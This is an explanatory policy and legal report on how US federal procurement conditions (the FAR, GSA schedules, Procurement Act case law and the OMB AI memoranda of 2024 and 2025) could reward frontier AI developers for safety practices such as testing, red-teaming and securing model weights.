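# Federal procurement conditions as a reward for frontier AI safety compliance

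## How does the federal government buy frontier AI, and where can a condition be attached?

The United States government buys artificial intelligence mainly from private companies, including frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which train the most capable general-purpose models. It can set procurement conditions, which are requirements a company must meet to win a government contract, keep it or be paid under it. Federal contracts already carry many of these conditions, on subjects as varied as unpaid taxes and arms control. A condition about safe AI development would have to go through the same procurement process.

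### The rulebook and the ways around it

Most federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a common rulebook that sets out the types of contract an agency may use, the checks it must make on a bidder and the clauses it must insert. Agencies add their own supplements. The FAR is being rewritten. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to cut it back to what statute requires, plus whatever else is necessary for simplicity, effective procurement, or economic and national security. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, covers the order among other recent changes. A safety condition added to the FAR would have to be required by statute or necessary for one of the purposes listed in the order.

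Agencies adopted the new text before formal rulemaking began, using class deviations, which are authorised departures from the regulations for a whole class of contracts. Many have since signed contracts on the new terms, as the law firm Wiley notes in *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*. Formal rulemaking began on 23 June 2026 with 20 parts of the FAR, and another 16 followed on 18 September. In *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), Wiley expected the rest before the end of the year and warned that the proposed rules go further than the deviation text. For now, the wording that governs an AI contract depends partly on when the agency signed it.

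Many federal buyers order from an existing catalogue instead of writing a new contract. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole civilian government, runs this catalogue, called the Multiple Award Schedule or Federal Supply Schedule. It lists products and services from vendors GSA has already approved, at prices it has already negotiated. Buyers use it because it is faster. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary FAR contract can take two years to award. In July 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memoranda set binding rules for how agencies buy and use AI, told agencies to move more of their common purchases to GSA. A month later GSA reported government-wide agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A condition in GSA's standard terms can therefore reach many buyers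 at once.

The federal government buys some frontier AI outside the FAR. Congress has authorized certain agencies to sign "other transaction" agreements, flexible deals that the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War) can use for research, prototypes and follow-on production. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed such agreements with four leading AI companies. The FAR's drafters said in the Federal Register (2025) that the FAR does not cover these agreements, in response to a commenter who asked how the rules on excluding contractors apply to them. A safety condition that existed only in the FAR would not apply to any of the four deals unless the Pentagon added it separately.

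Each of the four had a ceiling of $200 million. A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement. The obligation, which is the money it has legally committed, is usually far smaller. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* reports that obligations across all federal AI contracts rose from $675 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2026, while potential value rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion. Agencies had therefore committed about 15% of potential value in 2024 and about 8% in 2026. Some of that gap presumably reflects contracts too new to have drawn much spending. Because a ceiling guarantees no revenue by itself, a developer working out whether a condition is worth meeting would do well to ignore it.

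### One chatbot, from solicitation to renewal

Suppose a civilian department wants a chatbot to help 10,000 employees draft letters and search internal policy. It will pay a fixed subscription that totals more than the "simplified acquisition threshold", the dollar limit below which lighter rules apply. The department uses the GSA schedule.

Before the department can order from a developer's schedule contract, GSA must have found the developer "responsible". Under the rewritten rules in *FAR Overhaul*, a contracting officer (the official who signs for the government) who sees no clear indication of responsibility must find the company nonresponsible. The standards cover finances, ability to deliver on time, past performance, integrity and business ethics, and organisation and controls, including, where appropriate, "safety programs applicable to materials to be produced or services to be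 performed". That phrase concerns the goods or services under contract, so applying it to how a company tests every model it makes would be a stretch. Even so, the responsibility finding is the obvious place for a requirement about a developer's general conduct. *Responsibility Determinations Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (Manuel 2014) points out that responsibility is an attribute of the company, while price and qualifications are attributes of the bid.

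The older FAR text gave agencies more room to attach a condition. It told contracting officers to develop "special standards" of responsibility, with help from specialists, when a particular purchase or class of purchases made them necessary, and to apply those standards to every bidder. Schwabe's *Part 9—Contractor Qualifications* (2025), a marked-up comparison of the old and new versions, shows that the rewrite deletes this provision. *9.104-1 General standards* (2026), part of the codified FAR, still referred to it in March 2026, but an agency working from the deviation text no longer has it.

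An eligibility rule bars a company from competing at all unless the company meets it. Several existing rules concern conduct that has little to do with what the company is selling. Agencies may not buy from certain companies that have moved their legal home abroad. The Pentagon and several other agencies may not give contracts to a university that keeps military recruiters off its campus. Bidders on larger contracts must certify that they have not contributed to another country's breach of an arms control agreement with the United States. However, the recruiting and arms control rules both exempt commercial products and services, and a chatbot that a developer also sells to the public will usually count as commercial. An AI safety rule with the same exemption would exempt most of what frontier developers sell.

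Agencies can also require a product to pass set tests before award, which the FAR calls a qualification requirement. The head of the agency must first justify the requirement in writing, estimate what the testing will cost bidders, and choose the least restrictive version that serves the purpose. The agency must reevaluate the product whenever its maker has changed it enough to put the earlier result in doubt. For models that developers update every few months, that could mean almost continuous retesting.

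A developer must get through all this just to compete for orders, and if it fails, it can't win any of them. Failure can also hurt its chances at other agencies. If a contracting officer rejects a company over its performance record or integrity, and the contract is above the threshold, the finding generally goes into a federal database that other agencies' buyers must consult before making sizeable awards.

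When the department places an order, GSA's rules, *Ordering under the Federal Supply Schedule*, do not require it to repeat the responsibility check. It issues a request for quotations that describes the work and the basis for selection, tries to get at least three quotations, and orders from the vendor that offers the best value. A condition can be one factor in that comparison. For example, the department might give credit to a developer that submits to outside audit. The credit would apply only to that order, and a rival without an audit could still win on price or quality. Schedule buyers need not give formal scores, but they must judge quotations on the basis they announced. The department also needs someone who can judge the factor. Officials running an AI project for veterans' benefits claims told GAO that they had struggled to set effective evaluation factors because they lacked technical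 expertise.

The next place to attach a condition is in the contract's terms. OMB's current guidance calls for terms on government data, intellectual property, privacy and vendor lock-in, and GSA has had a standard clause for large language models since October 2026. A developer keeps getting paid if it follows the terms, but breaking them puts the contract at risk and may also hurt its next responsibility finding. Officials presume that a company with recent deficient performance is nonresponsible unless it has corrected the problem or could not have prevented it.

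Officials can enforce only what the contract contains, and a convenient contract often lacks the terms they need. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to get generative AI for disaster planning because a new one would have taken too long. It then found that it could not require the vendor to test the system after award. GSA once bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot that the agency had not requested. AI added this way may not be subject to any AI condition.

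The company that signs the contract may not be the one that trained the model. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude through a contract with the software company Palantir during the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro. A condition in such a contract binds the company that signed it, known as the prime contractor. To bind the developer as well, the government needs a flow-down term, which requires the prime contractor to include the same condition in its subcontracts. The developer must then comply or lose the prime contractor's business, and the prime contractor risks losing its own contract if the developer does not comply. Prime contractors normally vet their own subcontractors, but a contracting officer may judge a subcontractor's responsibility directly when that serves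 the government's interest.

A year on, the department has to decide whether to continue. If it bought through a blanket purchase agreement, a standing arrangement for repeat orders, officials must review the agreement every year or before they extend it. They ask whether it is still the best value and whether they can get further discounts "or other concessions". A new safety commitment could be one such concession. The developer now has more to lose than at the first sale, because it has a running income from the agreement and thousands of employees are used to its product. GSA can also revise schedule contracts in bulk through a "refresh". GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* reports that GSA's notice for the June 2026 refresh listed a new FAR clause that carries out an executive order. Vendors who want to stay in the catalogue then face a clause that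 was not there when they joined.

The government can exclude a company at any time. Suspension and debarment bar a company from new contracts across the executive branch unless an agency head finds a compelling reason for an exception, and the department must check the exclusion list before it places even a schedule order. The developer in effect loses the federal market. But officials may suspend or debar a company only for causes listed in the regulations, and only to protect the government, not to punish the company. Debarment is therefore a poor tool for penalising a developer whose testing is merely weak. Separate rules allow exclusion on supply chain grounds.

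### Why a condition can act as a reward

A procurement condition can reward safe development in the sense that only developers that meet it can receive the government's business. Seeking that business is voluntary, so a company that finds the condition too expensive can turn it down and keep selling to everyone else without breaking the law or paying a fine.

A regulatory statute could require every frontier developer to test new models for dangerous capabilities before release, and penalize violators whether or not they sold to the government. The same requirement in federal contracts reaches only the developers that want those contracts. How strongly it influences a developer depends on how the profit the company expects from federal work, plus any side benefits such as credibility with other customers, compares with the cost of complying.

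Developers that already do most of what a condition requires are the most likely to accept it, because complying costs them little, while those with careless practices face the highest costs and have the most reason to decline. A condition may therefore do more to preserve good practices than to create them, unless federal business is valuable enough to persuade reluctant developers. But some practices are hard to limit to one customer. If a developer tightens the security of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) to win a federal contract, every other user of that model benefits too.

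A company that has built its business around federal customers may also be unable to refuse a condition. The government, for its part, can weaken a condition by waiving it. For example, an agency head can waive the rule against contracting with companies that moved abroad if the waiver is for a specific contract and in the interest of national security. An official who badly wanted a particular model would have a strong reason to seek a similar waiver.

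### What "AI safety" means in a contract

People who write and discuss AI contracts use "safety" for duties that differ in scope and in who must act.

A developer-level safety practice applies to all of a developer's models. Examples include securing model weights, submitting to outside audit, and testing, before any customer gets access, whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. The duty falls on the developer and covers users who have never dealt with the government.

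A deployment-level safeguard applies to one government use of an AI system. Maven, a programme at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, uses AI to pick out potential targets in imagery, and people then assess them. That human review guards against errors in Maven, but it does not affect how the supplier trains its models or protects them from theft.

A usage restriction is a developer's contractual limit on what a customer may do with its model, such as a licence term that forbids mass surveillance. It binds the government, so a procurement condition can require a developer to give it up. An any-lawful-use term does this by letting the government use a model for every lawful purpose, regardless of the developer's restrictions.

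A system can easily have strong deployment-level safeguards and weak developer-level ones, or the reverse. The contract for the department's chatbot could require an employee to check every letter before it goes out, while the developer leaves its weights poorly guarded. It could also require rigorous testing before release but remove every usage restriction. The post-award testing that the emergency agency could not get from its vendor was a deployment-level safeguard, because it concerned how well one system worked at one task. A developer can meet any number of such requirements without changing how it builds its models, so a contract meant to reward safer development would have to cover developer-level practice.

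## Does the law allow contracts to depend on a developer's safety practices?

A president who wanted federal contracts to cover developer-level safety practices would probably rely on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, known as the Procurement Act. Presidents have used it to put conditions about wages, unions and vaccination into contracts, and unions, companies and states have repeatedly sued over these conditions. Appeals courts disagree about how much power the act gives. A requirement to test how well the purchased model does its job should survive a challenge in any of these courts, but a requirement covering everything a developer does is much riskier unless Congress authorises it by law.

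### The "economy and efficiency" test

Congress passed the act after a commission found "shocking instances of wasteful practices" in government purchasing, as Judge Grant recounts in *State of Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022). The act's purpose, stated in its opening section, is to provide the government with "an economical and efficient system" for buying things. Section 121(a) allows the president to set policies that he "considers necessary to carry out" the act, as long as they are consistent with it. Presidents have argued that these two provisions together allow them to impose any condition that makes procurement more economical or efficient.

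The leading case is *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Indus. Organizations v. Kahn* (1979), which arose from President Carter's fight against inflation. Carter set voluntary standards for wage and price increases, then ordered agencies to deny contracts above $5 million to companies that did not comply. Labor unions sued, but the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the order. The court found a "sufficiently close nexus" between the programme and the goals of economy and efficiency, because companies that held down their prices would charge the government less. Carter's standards applied to a company's pay and prices generally, so *Kahn* is the best precedent for a condition that covers a company's whole business.

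Wright also warned that the act did not give the president a "blank check", and two judges who agreed with him wrote separately to stress how narrow the decision was. But Justice Department lawyers later cited *Kahn* as proof that Congress had given presidents "broad-ranging authority" over procurement.

A condition can pass this test and still fail because it conflicts with another statute. President Clinton barred agencies from contracting with employers that permanently replaced workers during a lawful strike. In *Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit struck down the order, holding that the National Labor Relations Act overrode it. The court read the Act as giving employers a right to hire permanent replacements, which Clinton could not use the government's buying power to take away. The journal article *AFL-CIO v. Allbaugh* describes this reading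 of labor law as arguably too broad. If Congress passed an AI law that deliberately left developers free to choose which models to test, a procurement condition that removed that choice could conflict with the law in the same way.

The government has argued that courts should review such orders more leniently because a company can do business elsewhere. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument for labor law in *UAW-Labor Employment and Training Corp. v. Chao* (2003). The court held that the government gets no leniency for being a customer when it uses a purchase to regulate companies.

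*Chao* also shows how loose the economy-and-efficiency test had become. President George W. Bush had required contractors to post notices telling employees they did not have to join a union. The court accepted that the notices could make workers more productive and upheld the order, though it conceded that the order might raise procurement costs. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* concludes that even an "attenuated link" to economy and efficiency may be enough.

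The Fourth Circuit was stricter in 1981, when it ruled against applying the contractor rules to an insurer that sold workers' compensation coverage to federal contractors. It found the connection between the insurer's employment practices and the cost of federal contracts too weak to justify applying them. A developer whose model reaches an agency through a prime contractor is in a somewhat similar position, although the model is a far larger part of what the agency is paying for.

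### The split over vaccines and wages

In September 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to make contractors follow Covid-19 safety guidance. The guidance required vaccination for employees who worked on a federal contract or shared a workplace with someone who did. Seven states sued in Georgia, and the case reached the Eleventh Circuit. Judge Grant conceded that the mandate "would stand up nicely" if a perceived link to efficiency were enough, since vaccination could plausibly reduce absences. But she concluded that such a link was not enough, because the Procurement Act's statement of purpose explains the statute without granting any power. In her view, the president may only direct officials to use the powers that the rest of the act gives them.

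Those powers concern the purchase itself. Agencies may specify what a product must do, how well it must perform or how the supplier must design it. Grant found nothing that let every agency set health standards for its contractors' workforces, and she held that such a consequential power would need clear authorisation from Congress. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits also ruled against the mandate. The Fifth Circuit observed that the government's theory would let a president make contractors certify that their employees take daily vitamins and live in smoke-free homes. The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate in 2023 but vacated its opinion later that year, after Biden ended the requirement.

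Biden's $15 minimum wage for contractors divided the courts again. In 2024 the Tenth Circuit upheld the rule as it applied to businesses with permits to offer recreation services, reasoning that it promoted economy and efficiency. Later that year a Ninth Circuit panel held that Biden had exceeded his authority. Judge Nelson (2024), in *State of Nebraska v. Su*, largely followed Grant's reasoning, though he credited it to her alone, not her court. He found no specific provision of the act that could support a nationwide wage.

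Nelson thought the wage rule would fail even the looser test. The Labor Department had estimated that the rule would cost contractors an extra $1.7 billion a year. It expected them to pass some of that on to the government, and it did not estimate the savings from higher productivity and lower staff turnover. A president issuing a safety order would benefit from better numbers, such as an estimate of what it costs agencies when a developer suffers a breach or suddenly withdraws a model.

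The Fifth Circuit upheld the same wage order on 4 February 2025, then vacated its opinion as moot on 28 March, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Texas v. Biden* case page. President Trump had cancelled the increase two weeks earlier (Spezzamonte, 2025, *5th Circ. Nixes Fed Contractor Wage Decision After Trump EO*). The Supreme Court left the underlying question open in 1979, and presidents have repeatedly withdrawn orders that might have brought it back to the Court.

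In April 2026, Chief Judge Pryor's Eleventh Circuit panel sided with the president in *Associated Builders and Contractors Florida First Coast Chapter v. General Services Administration* (2026). It refused to block another Biden order, which Trump has kept, requiring contractors on federal construction projects worth $35 million or more to sign project labor agreements. These agreements with unions set the terms of employment for one project. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Project Labor Agreements and Executive Order 14063* (2026), the panel held that presidents have substantial discretion to decide which conditions are necessary, and it relied on Biden's finding that the agreements help large projects finish efficiently. In June, the builders asked the full court to rehear the case.

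Grant wrote in the same circuit, so her narrower reading may now carry less weight there. But a project labor agreement governs work that the government is paying for, so the ruling is weaker support for a condition on the rest of a company's business.

Presidents have not become more cautious about using the Procurement Act. Trump cited it again in November 2026, in the executive order *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026). Tillipman (2026) argues in *Trump's new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress' oversight authority* that the order leaves contractors to choose between risking their business's survival and facing contempt proceedings later.

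### Three sample safety conditions

The department that wants a chatbot for 10,000 employees could require the developer to test the model before award. Tests of whether the chatbot leaks personal data or obeys malicious instructions hidden in a document are directly relevant to how well it will do its job. Requiring them easily passes the *Kahn* test because data breaches cost money. It also fits Grant's reading, since agencies may set minimum performance standards for what they buy.

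A test of whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon is harder to justify, because the department's employees draft letters and most of the people the test protects are outside the government. The department could argue that the developer might have to withdraw a dangerous model, which would interrupt the service. But that link is less direct, even though the test concerns the model the department is buying.

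The department might also require the developer to test all its models, including those it sells only to the public. It is not paying for those models, and their flaws will not affect its letters. Its best argument is that a developer's models have a lot in common. If the developer keeps them on the same systems, a thief who gets in through one may reach the others. The model the department uses next year may also be one the developer is still training. That might be enough under the lenient D.C. Circuit test. But Grant and Nelson would ask which provision of the act lets a department set requirements for products it is not buying, and it is hard to name one.

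The department could keep much of the benefit with a narrower condition. It could require the developer to test every model it may supply during the contract, including updates, and to secure every system where it stores them. Each part of that condition relates to something the department will use.

A company-wide safety policy, such as a promise to stop developing any model that crosses a danger threshold, has the weakest link to the purchase. It governs decisions that the developer may make years before a sale, and it could leave the department worse off as a customer if the developer holds back a model that the department wanted. Supporters could point out that Carter's standards in *Kahn* were also company-wide, but those standards restrained prices, including the prices the government pays. A safety policy helps with the purchase mainly by making the developer a more dependable supplier.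 It is therefore closer to the vaccine mandate, which also promised a broad public benefit and a smaller, indirect benefit to federal contracts.

The link between a contract and the developer's safety practices is stronger when the agency has an unusual need. An intelligence agency that puts a model on classified networks may care a great deal about who at the developer can alter the model's weights, and could reasonably ask for company-wide controls on access. The agency would have to explain that need for the particular contract, and a president could not establish it for every agency at once.

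### Competition, commercial terms and free speech

Even a condition closely related to the purchase must comply with the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984. The Act requires agencies to seek "full and open competition", which means letting every responsible supplier bid. Agencies may include restrictive conditions only to the extent that their needs require or the law authorises.

The builders in the 2026 case argued that mandatory labor agreements broke this rule by shutting out non-union companies. Pryor disagreed because officials could grant exceptions, including when the requirement would substantially reduce the number of bidders. If officials applied those exceptions faithfully, the order could not conflict with the competition statute. A president who wanted a safety order to survive a similar challenge would include similar exceptions, though these, like waivers, could weaken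 the condition.

A court can reject a requirement in a particular purchase even if the executive order behind it stands. In January 2025 the Court of Federal Claims, which hears protests from disappointed bidders, ruled against labor-agreement requirements in several solicitations. One agency had deleted its own market data, which showed that the requirement would reduce competition and raise costs, and had deferred to the president's policy judgment. In December Judge Holte (2025), in *Brasfield & Gorrie, LLC v. The United States*, held the requirement improper in a contract for a pump station in Louisiana. The Army's only market research on the requirement was nine companies' answers to a notice. But the court can rule only on the purchase being protested. Holte could not block the executive order, so a company that objects to a condition may have to protest one solicitation after another.

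Only a handful of companies make the most capable AI models, so a condition that excludes one of them removes a large share of the competition, more than it would in construction. An agency would need to ask suppliers beforehand whether they could comply, keep a record of their answers, and explain why a milder requirement would not meet its needs.

Another obstacle is the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, which requires agencies to prefer products already sold on the open market. As far as practicable, agencies must buy these products using only clauses that implement a law or executive order, or that match standard commercial practice. A president can therefore add a safety clause to commercial contracts by executive order more easily than an agency acting alone, which would have to argue that ordinary customers accept similar terms. That argument is plausible for a security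 audit of the product, but ordinary customers have little reason to ask about models they do not use. OMB has also issued a memorandum to increase commercial buying, according to Morgan Lewis' *GovCon Update* (2026), a law firm's bulletin.

The First Amendment limits conditions on speech, including speech outside the contract. In the main precedent, *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV/AIDS abroad adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution and sex trafficking. Chief Justice Roberts explained that the government may decide what its money pays for and attach conditions that define the programme, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside it. The requirement did so because a group that had to profess the government's view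 as its own could not then set that view aside when spending private money.

Most safety conditions would avoid this problem because they regulate conduct, such as running a test or securing a server, that expresses no opinion. Pryor's panel rejected the First Amendment claim partly because the builders had not shown that signing a labor agreement would significantly impede any expression. A condition requiring developers to adopt a policy declaring that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe would be much closer to the HIV/AIDS case, since it would compel them to take a side in a public debate. Requiring a developer to publish test results falls in between. Courts have generally tolerated rules that make companies disclose plain facts about their products, but a developer could object if the condition required it to publish contested judgments about risk.

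The First Amendment also protects existing contractors from retaliation for their speech. The Supreme Court established this in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), in which a contractor had criticised the county he hauled rubbish for. Anthropic has raised a retaliation claim in its litigation with the Pentagon.

### What Congress could authorise

The government has wide freedom to choose its suppliers and set its terms, but that freedom belongs first to Congress. Grant drew this principle from a 1940 Supreme Court decision and stressed that the vaccine case was about whether Congress had authorised the mandate, not whether Congress had the power to authorise it. Congress has often used contracts to pursue wider aims. It requires many contractors to pay locally prevailing wages, and it lets agencies reject suppliers that pose cybersecurity risks.

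The Clean Air Act is a particularly close model. A company convicted of certain pollution crimes may not perform federal contracts at the facility where it committed the offence, and the Environmental Protection Agency can extend the ban to the company's other facilities. The ban applies even if the pollution has nothing to do with the goods the government is buying. Congress could write a similar eligibility rule for AI, barring agencies from buying any model from a developer that releases other models without testing them for dangerous capabilities. It could expressly apply the rule to commercial products and authorise the resulting limit on competition. The president would not be relying on the Procurement Act, so the rule's link to the purchase would no longer matter under that act.

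A statute would also last longer than an executive order. Since 1992 presidents have used orders to ban, permit, encourage and require project labor agreements. Agencies must follow an order while it stands. When the Pentagon and GSA told their buyers in February 2025 to stop requiring the agreements, unions sued, and a federal court set the instructions aside. But a new president can revoke an order on the first day in office. A developer deciding whether to build a large testing team would have good reason to give less weight to a reward that might disappear after the next election.

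However, a condition that Congress authorises must still comply with the First Amendment. The condition that the Supreme Court struck down in the HIV/AIDS case was part of a statute.

### When a broken promise becomes fraud

If a developer accepts a valid condition and then breaks it without telling anyone, the agency could end the contract or seek damages for breach. The developer could also be liable under the False Claims Act. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money may owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of more than $14,000 for each claim. "Knowingly" covers deliberate or reckless disregard of the truth as well as lying, but not honest mistakes.

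Suppose a contract requires the developer to test every new model for dangerous capabilities before release and to certify each quarter that it has done so. The developer releases a model without testing it, a manager who knows this signs the certification anyway, and the company invoices the government. Submitting that invoice can be fraud even if the model works perfectly, because the invoice is a claim for federal money that the company has supported with a statement it knows is false.

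A company may be liable without signing any certification. *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) concerned a clinic that billed Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, for counselling by staff who lacked the required licences. The Supreme Court held that a bill can be fraudulent if it describes the service but omits a violation that makes the description misleading.

In either situation the falsehood must be "material", meaning that it could naturally influence the government's decision to pay. The Court called this a demanding standard. If a contract calls a requirement a condition of payment, that helps to show that the requirement is material but does not prove it. If officials know that a supplier is violating a requirement and pay anyway, that is strong evidence that the requirement is not material.

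Drafters can try to settle in advance whether compliance is material to payment. Trump's January 2025 order on diversity programmes required contractors to agree that their compliance with anti-discrimination law is material, and a safety clause could contain the same kind of agreement. Officials would still have to treat compliance as material in practice. If an agency kept paying a supplier that it knew had skipped a test, because thousands of employees relied on the chatbot, the supplier would have a defence. The supplier's position would be even stronger if the agency had never bought the untested model, because the supplier could argue that the agency received exactly what it paid for and lost nothing.

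Private citizens can sue under the act on the government's behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. For a safety condition, these suits may matter as much as the damages, because federal buyers would struggle to find out whether a developer had run a test, but its own engineers would know. The threat of such suits also gives developers a reason to insist on precise wording. A court could hardly call a promise as vague as "develop AI responsibly" false, but it could judge whether a company ran a named test before a given date.

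## What did the OMB memoranda of 2024 and 2025 ask of AI suppliers?

The Biden and Trump administrations both told agencies to ask mainly for deployment-level safeguards in their AI contracts. The Biden administration came closer to rewarding developer-level practice, because it told agencies to require companies selling general-purpose generative AI to hand over their safety test results. But for an ordinary office chatbot, that requirement covered only solicitations issued during eleven days in spring 2025. The Trump administration then rescinded it and put nothing similar in its place.

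OMB gave its instructions in four memoranda. In 2024, under the Biden administration, it issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), on how agencies use AI, and *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-24-18), on how they buy it. On 3 April 2025, under the Trump administration, it replaced them with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), on use, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22), on buying.

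These memoranda bind agencies, so they affect suppliers only through contract terms. Congress prompted the two memoranda on procurement through the Advancing American AI Act, which told OMB to find a way to align AI contracts with its guidance on agencies' own use of AI. That instruction points towards deployment-level safeguards, since the guidance is mostly about how officials use systems that others have already built.

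### From "rights-impacting" to "high-impact"

In M-24-10, OMB made the safeguards depend on what an agency used AI for, not on whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision that significantly affected a particular person's or organisation's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services, as with software that screens tenants. It was "safety-impacting" if its output could significantly affect the safety of human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets, as with software that controls a dam's safety functions.

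Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt minimum practices for such AI or stop using it. They had to assess its likely impact, test it in realistic conditions, have someone outside the development team review it, and monitor it afterwards. For rights-impacting AI, they also had to check whether it performed worse for some demographic groups and tell people when it led to a decision against them. They had to let people opt out and deal with a human where practicable.

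In M-25-21, OMB merged the two groups into "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on matters such as civil rights, health or public services. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. They must still test the AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, provide human oversight and offer appeals. They no longer have to notify people, let them opt out or check separately for demographic disparities. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes the new guidance as similar to the old, which is fair for the core practices.

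But M-25-21 made the practices easier to avoid. Agencies may skip them for a pilot of limited scale and duration if the chief AI officer, the agency's senior official for AI, certifies the pilot. M-24-10 and M-25-21 both list purposes that agencies must presume to be covered, such as diagnosing patients or screening job applicants. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could decide that a listed use did not qualify, and only after a documented risk assessment, whereas M-25-21 allows another official to decide this and notify the chief AI officer in writing.

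The department's chatbot for 10,000 employees would usually fall outside these categories, because drafting letters and searching internal policy do not decide anyone's rights or benefits. If staff began approving benefit claims mainly on the chatbot's advice, that use would become high-impact, even though the model and its developer's practices had not changed.

### Which purchases the memoranda leave out

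All four memoranda exempt AI that is part of a national security system, which roughly means a system that agencies use for classified information, intelligence, military command or weapons. The Pentagon is a covered agency, so the rules can apply to its routine office software, but not to AI inside a weapon or a classified network. The memoranda on buying AI exempt the intelligence agencies altogether, and the memoranda on using AI exempt them from the minimum practices.

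This is the most important gap for developer-level safety. OMB's rules do not require an intelligence agency that runs a model on classified networks to demand anything of the developer, even though such an agency has perhaps the best legal case for demanding company-wide security.

The buying memoranda also exempt common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that corrects grammar. A chatbot subscription is still covered because AI is its main purpose. The memoranda don't cover AI that a contractor chooses to use while doing other work for the government. In M-25-22, OMB suggests only that agencies consider whether to require contractors to disclose such use.

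The timing created another gap, of almost six months, when new solicitations fell under neither set of terms. M-24-18 applied to most AI contracts only if the agency issued the solicitation on or after 23 March 2025, 180 days after the memorandum. OMB rescinded it on 3 April. Its replacement, M-25-22, also had a 180-day delay, so its terms applied to solicitations from 30 September. GSA reported its government-wide agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2025, during this gap. But M-25-22 does apply to older contracts once an agency uses an option to renew or extend them.

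### What the contracts had to contain

The table compares the two pairs of memoranda on the subjects that matter most to suppliers.

| Subject | 2024: M-24-10 and M-24-18 | 2025: M-25-21 and M-25-22 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and monitoring | Agencies test rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI before use, and contracts must let them keep evaluating it | Agencies test high-impact AI before use, and all covered AI contracts must allow regular evaluation | Kept, and monitoring terms extended to more contracts |
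| Documentation | For rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, agencies must consider asking for eight kinds of information, including training data and known limitations | For high-impact AI, suppliers should provide enough information for the agency's impact assessment | Narrowed |
| Government data for training | Best practice is a permanent ban on training commercial AI with agency data | Required data terms should include a permanent ban covering non-public data, unless the agency consents | Strengthened |
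| Vendor lock-in | Terms on knowledge transfer, portability, rights to code and pricing | Terms on the same subjects | Kept |
| American-made AI | No preference | Agencies should make the most of AI developed and produced in the United States | Added |
| Frontier or generative models | Suppliers of general-purpose generative AI must document training, testing and red-teaming, and try to filter known abuse imagery from training data | No specific duty, though OMB planned a buying guide for generative AI | Dropped |

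The 2025 testing terms require the agency to use its own data for independent evaluations. The supplier should not have access to that data, since a developer could otherwise train its model to do well on the test. The supplier must give the agency enough access and time to run the evaluation. These terms would have given the Federal Emergency Management Agency the post-award testing that its contract lacked. OMB also encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before deployment, or that the supplier return to the old version if the new one fails.

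Under M-24-18, contracts could not stop agencies from disclosing how they test AI or what they find. M-25-22 protects only internal disclosure, so a supplier can negotiate to keep poor results from the public and possibly from other agencies. In 2025, OMB also dropped a term that required suppliers, wherever practicable, to report serious AI incidents promptly, usually within 72 hours. That term had applied only to rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, and only to failures of the system the agency had bought.

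The preference for American AI is the only new condition that is more about the company than the product's performance. It rewards developers for building their models in the United States, regardless of how carefully they test them. OMB did not define how much of the work must take place there.

Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, explained the changes in the White House announcement by blaming "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for agencies' slow adoption of AI.

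### How close did OMB come to a developer-level condition?

In M-24-10, OMB "encouraged" but did not require agencies to put risk management terms in contracts for generative AI, and particularly for "dual-use foundation models", the Biden administration's name for powerful general models that could pose serious security risks. The suggested terms included "requiring results of internal or external testing and evaluation".

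Six months later, M-24-18 made something similar mandatory for "general use enterprise-wide generative AI". The term covered a broadly capable model that an agency buys for general tasks across several offices, or through a shared contract such as the GSA schedule. The department's chatbot would qualify even if nobody used it for a consequential decision. The rule depended on the kind of model being bought, unlike most of OMB's safeguards, which depend on how the agency uses it.

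A supplier of such a model had to document its testing before deployment, the steps it took to fix any problems, and the results of its red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model behave dangerously), including any relevant tests by outside parties. OMB encouraged agencies to ask for results on a list of risks that included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information. Agencies could count test reports from the US AI Safety Institute towards the requirement. The institute, a Commerce Department body, has since been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

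Developers usually red-team a model before they release it to anyone, so a federal demand for the results could encourage testing that protects every user. A company that had done no red-teaming would have had no results to submit. Agencies also had to compare rival products on safety and security as well as on cost and performance, so better test results could have helped a developer win an order.

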